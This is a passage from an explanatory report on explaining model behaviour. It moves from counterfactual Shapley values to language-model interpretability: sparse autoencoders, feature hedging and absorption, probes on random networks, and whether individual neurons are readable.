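Across 124 other randomized trials, FADO's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured treatment effects. CausalPFN, a similar network for which the user specifies the treatment column, reached 0.96. In a randomized trial, however, comparing the average outcomes of the two groups already estimates the effect. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features, not for estimating effect sizes.

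### Causes of a single event

Average effects may not explain why something happened to a particular person. Lee and colleagues imagine that 10 percent of people get a flu shot, which reduces the risk of flu from 91 to 1 percent and never causes it. Alice has had a shot but catches flu anyway. The do-Shapley value of her shot is −0.81, the difference between a risk of 1 percent and the population's average of 82 percent. This value describes what shots do in general, but Alice's shot made no difference, because anyone who gets flu despite the shot would also have got it without one.

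Lee and colleagues therefore propose counterfactual Shapley values, which compare what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person if some of the features had taken other values. Their method gives Alice's shot a value of zero.

These values are even harder to learn from data. By the report's Explanatory Impossibility Theorem, observational data alone provide no information about any counterfactual Shapley value when the variables are binary and every combination of their values can occur. For any such data, one causal system that fits them gives a feature the highest possible Shapley value, and another gives it the lowest. Flaxman and colleagues cite a later version of the report for the broader claim that no method can meet all the requirements for a good explanation without causal assumptions.

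Experiments and a correct graph may not be enough either. Suppose an investor either buys a stock or bets against it, and the price is equally likely to rise or fall. The chance of a profit is 50 percent either way, so an experiment would show that the choice has no average effect. But if the investor bought and the price rose, buying explains the profit, because betting against the stock would have lost money. If we replaced the investor's choice with a coin toss that has nothing to do with the stock, the data and the experimental results would look the same, but the coin would explain nothing. The counterfactual Shapley value is 1/2 for the investor's choice and 0 for the coin, and we can tell the two cases apart only if we know how the profit comes about.

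## Do the same two problems arise inside language models?

A model of loan defaults has a column for income, so an analyst can ask what happens when income changes. A language model's input is instead a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The seventh token may be "bank" in one text and "the" in the next, so a position in the sequence doesn't have a fixed meaning as a column does. A score for each word also doesn't show what the model computes from that word. Researchers therefore often explain a language model by describing its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

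At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which has 2,304 numbers in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. Many researchers assume that an activation is roughly a sum of features, each a direction in the space of activations. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "noun" and "starts with C". A space with 2,304 dimensions can hold only 2,304 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more nearly perpendicular ones. A network could therefore represent more concepts than it has dimensions, a hypothesis that researchers call superposition.

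If the hypothesis is right, single neurons should be hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) cited a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding. Many researchers turned instead to sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to find the directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

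1. Run the language model on a large amount of text, and record the activation a at one layer for every token.
2. An encoder converts each activation into a list f of numbers, one for each of the autoencoder's units, called latents: f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A latent fires when its number is above zero.
3. A decoder rebuilds the activation: â = W_dec f + b_dec. Each latent has a fixed direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the latents that fire, in proportion to their numbers.
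4. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimize the loss

   loss = |a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

5. Researchers read the texts on which each latent fires most strongly, and describe what they have in common.

The first term of the loss rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards sparsity, meaning that few latents fire at once. The coefficient λ balances the two. Some versions drop the second term and instead keep only the k largest numbers. Ideally, each latent represents one internal feature.

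### Feature hedging

Internal features are dependent because concepts occur together in text. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) studied how this dependence affects an autoencoder with too few latents. They simulated activations from two internal features, f₁ and f₂, represented by perpendicular directions of length 1. They trained an autoencoder with a single latent, which should represent f₁ and ignore f₂. In every version of the simulation, f₁ fired in 25 percent of cases.

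| Relationship | f₂ fires when f₁ does | f₂ fires when f₁ doesn't | Direction of the latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | f₁ |
| f₂ fires only with f₁ | 20% | 0% | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| Positive correlation | 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂, unless λ is high |
| Negative correlation | 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂ |

The mixing comes from the reconstruction term. In another of their examples, f₁ fires alone in 30 percent of cases, together with f₂ in 10 percent, and neither fires in the rest. If the encoder and decoder share one direction l of length 1, and there are no constants, the squared error for an activation a is |a|² − (l · a)². We can compare the correct direction with the one that minimizes the average error:

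| Direction of the latent | Error when f₁ fires alone | Error when both fire | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.96f₁ + 0.29f₂ | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The mixed direction is slightly wrong in the common case but much less wrong in the rare one. A stronger sparsity penalty does not help, because f₂ never fires without f₁, so mixing in f₂ does not make the latent fire more often. Regression behaves similarly when a feature is missing. In the earlier example, retraining the model without x₁ gave x₂ a coefficient of 1.9 instead of 1.

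With two latents, the autoencoder learned both correlated features correctly. But if one feature fires only when the other does, a wider autoencoder has a different fault, called absorption. For example, a latent for American cities may not fire on "New York" because a latent for New York fires instead. Firing one latent rather than two keeps the sparsity penalty low. Narrowing an autoencoder to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

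The analogy with input features fails here, because dependence in an autoencoder changes the features themselves, before anyone scores them. Income and rent, by contrast, remain separate columns however an analyst divides the credit between them.

### Hedging in language models

Nobody knows the true internal features of a language model, so Chanin and colleagues measured hedging indirectly. They trained an autoencoder on 250 million tokens, added 64 latents and trained it on another 250 million. An old latent should lose any part of a feature that a new latent now represents. They measured how far the old latents moved along the new latents' directions and subtracted the movement along random directions.

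They used two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and autoencoders with 128 to 65,536 latents. Hedging occurred in every autoencoder, but was much worse in those with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one case, they added a single latent, which came to fire on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly for such links. This kind of dependence produces hedging in the simulation.

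Their proposed repair starts from matryoshka autoencoders, which contain smaller autoencoders nested inside larger ones. Each level must reconstruct the activation by itself, which discourages absorption, but the small inner levels hedge. Because hedging adds some of f₂ to the latent for f₁ and absorption subtracts some, Chanin and colleagues weighted the levels so that the two errors would roughly cancel:

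loss = Σ βₘ × (loss of level m).

In a simulation with one general feature and three specific ones, giving the inner level a weight of 0.25 recovered all four almost perfectly. When the specific features fired at different rates, no single weight canceled every error. The weighted autoencoders for Gemma had five levels, each with 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. They beat both standard and ordinary matryoshka autoencoders on several tests, including how well a single latent could identify a concept, but higher weights did better on a test of removing unwanted concepts.

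The number of latents that fire matters too. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso simulated 50 features, of which 11 fired on average, and allowed the autoencoder only five latents at a time. The trained autoencoder mixed correlated features and had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one they built from the true features. Choosing the autoencoder with the better reconstruction would therefore reject the correct one. They suggest choosing the number of latents that makes the decoder's directions least similar to each other, which gave the correct number in the simulation. They conclude that most autoencoders in common use let too few latents fire.

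### Matching pursuit and knockoffs

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) addresses a related difficulty with features whose directions are similar. The paper calls such features "correlated", whether or not they occur together. An ordinary encoder scores all directions at once, which works reliably only if they are nearly perpendicular. For example, if two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.8 and the activation equals the first, an encoder using these directions scores them 1 and 0.8. Both features may then fire although only one is present.

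Their encoder instead uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing:

1. Find the direction that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract that direction's contribution.
3. Find the direction that best matches the remainder, and repeat for a fixed number of steps.

In the example, subtracting the first direction leaves nothing, so the second isn't used. But the algorithm is greedy, like CART. If an activation contained both directions equally and the autoencoder also had a direction halfway between them, the algorithm would choose the halfway one. Costa and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits, which it reconstructed better than four ordinary autoencoders did. It first chose directions that looked like whole digits and then added pen strokes. These tests don't show whether the method recovers the concepts in a language model, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's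 result is a reason not to rely on reconstruction alone.

Other work takes the latents as given and tests which are relevant to a task. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied knockoffs, the artificial copies described earlier, to a small language model, Pythia-70M. Of 32,768 latents, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation on 4,096 sentences from movie reviews, and tested which helped predict whether a review was positive. The method selected 129, with a target of at most 10 percent false discoveries.

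Enkhbayar describes the other 75 percent as noise or spurious correlations, but some may carry real information. As with input features, knockoffs can reject an informative latent if another latent duplicates it. The false discovery rate is also approximate, because the knockoffs are generated as if latents were normally distributed, whereas sparse latents are often exactly zero. The test compares latents with the reviews' labels, so even a selected latent may have no effect on the model's output.

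### Intervening on activations

Researchers can test whether the model uses a latent or a neuron by intervening on its activation. They run the model on a text, replace the activation with zero or with its value from another text, let the remaining layers compute as usual, and compare the outputs. This is much easier than finding the effect of a drug or a discount, because the network's code specifies the complete causal graph and there are no unmeasured confounders within the network. Researchers can therefore measure the effect of any activation directly, without the assumptions that back-door adjustment needs.

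*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats networks as causal models in this way, but argues that measured effects often fit more than one explanation. Its smallest example has an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal components copy it, A = X and B = X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. To test whether a part of a network is the circuit responsible for a behavior, researchers often switch off everything outside that part and check that the output stays the same.

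| Components left on | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (full network) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four circuits pass the usual check, which covers only the columns for X = 0 and X = 1. Switching off either component alone changes nothing, so each appears irrelevant, just as two identical input features each had a conditional importance of zero. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. With ten copies instead of two, 1,023 circuits would pass, and ten of them would tie for smallest.

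Philosophers call an output overdetermined when several pathways are each sufficient to produce it. The paper cites evidence of this in real networks, where switching off an apparently important component may change little because others compensate. It also cites Méloux and colleagues (2025), who searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behavior, even after requiring the explanations to be accurate and minimal.

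The last two columns of the table show interventions that distinguish the two circuits. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the real network outputs 1 but a circuit containing only B outputs 0, which rules that circuit out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit containing only A. These interventions put the network in a state that never occurs naturally, with one copy at 1 and the other at 0, which is acceptable for the same reason as in a model audit. But artificial activations can mislead if they trigger a pathway that the network does not normally use for the behavior. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the pathways.

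### Explanations of random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. They deliberately didn't correct for testing many brain regions at once, and a standard analysis found some that appeared to respond. The AI equivalent is to apply an explanation method to a network with random weights. According to the paper, researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits, among other methods.

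The paper reports experiments with probes, which are simple models that predict a property of the text from a network's activations. On 1,000 movie reviews, probes predicted sentiment better than chance from every layer of BERT, an early language model. But none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies of BERT. Random weights still give different words different activations, so a probe can learn which activations go with good reviews. When probes predicted parts of speech, only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on random networks. When they predicted the locations of named places, probes on the final layers of another model, Pythia-160m, clearly did better than probes on versions with random layers, although the representations of individual tokens already contained much of the information.

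To test an explanation, the paper proposes the following:

1. Choose a score, such as a probe's accuracy or how well a circuit reproduces the model's behavior.
2. Apply the whole method to the trained network and record the score.
3. Apply it to many random networks of the same design.
4. Calculate

   p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks).

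With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Researchers can also randomize a single layer, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model, depending on which alternative they want to rule out. The paper calls ruling out a random network "a low bar", because a method that passes the test may still leave several possible explanations.

The paper gives two reasons why several explanations may fit. Probes and autoencoders face underspecification because they look for patterns in recorded activations, and many different patterns may fit equally well, like the models in a Rashomon set. Methods that intervene face overdetermination because the network actually contains several pathways, each sufficient on its own. Allowing only simpler explanations helps with underspecification, while overdetermination requires more varied interventions. If several explanations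 remain, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

The probe experiments are not themselves evidence of either problem. A probe on a random network correctly detects information about sentiment in the activations. But concluding that the network computes sentiment confuses an association in the data with what the model does.

### Are single neurons readable after all?

In autumn 2026, several researchers challenged the reason for using autoencoders. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, and about another 7 percent have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one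 job. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, the neuron for cats and cars in this account responds to a V shape that both have in common.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested another model in more detail. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. A second AI model, given written descriptions of the neurons, could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison was with random text, which makes the task easier.

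In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic examined what neurons add to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking program and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", because the program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel's author is John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Earlier that year, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents.

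These findings only partly ease the problem of dependence. Neurons belong to the model itself, so there is no second network whose reconstruction loss could merge correlated features. But neurons still fire together, so researchers still have to divide credit among them. It is also unclear how much of a model the findings cover. Readable neurons would not contradict Linsefors (2026), who in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* expects no superposition in neurons but something like it in the residual stream, the running total of activations that passes information between layers.

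Larger models also have more neurons to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed per token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models.

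The findings help less with redundant pathways. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. A researcher who switches neurons off one at a time could therefore conclude that none of them matters, as with A and B. Readable neurons still make it easier to find the whole group, since most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons could also steer a model's behavior about as well as methods that require training.

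Even when researchers measure an effect inside a network precisely, they are measuring an effect on the model's output. If a language model trained on the Pittsburgh hospital records had an internal feature for asthma, strengthening that feature might lower the predicted risk of death, but this would not show that it is safe to send asthmatic patients home.
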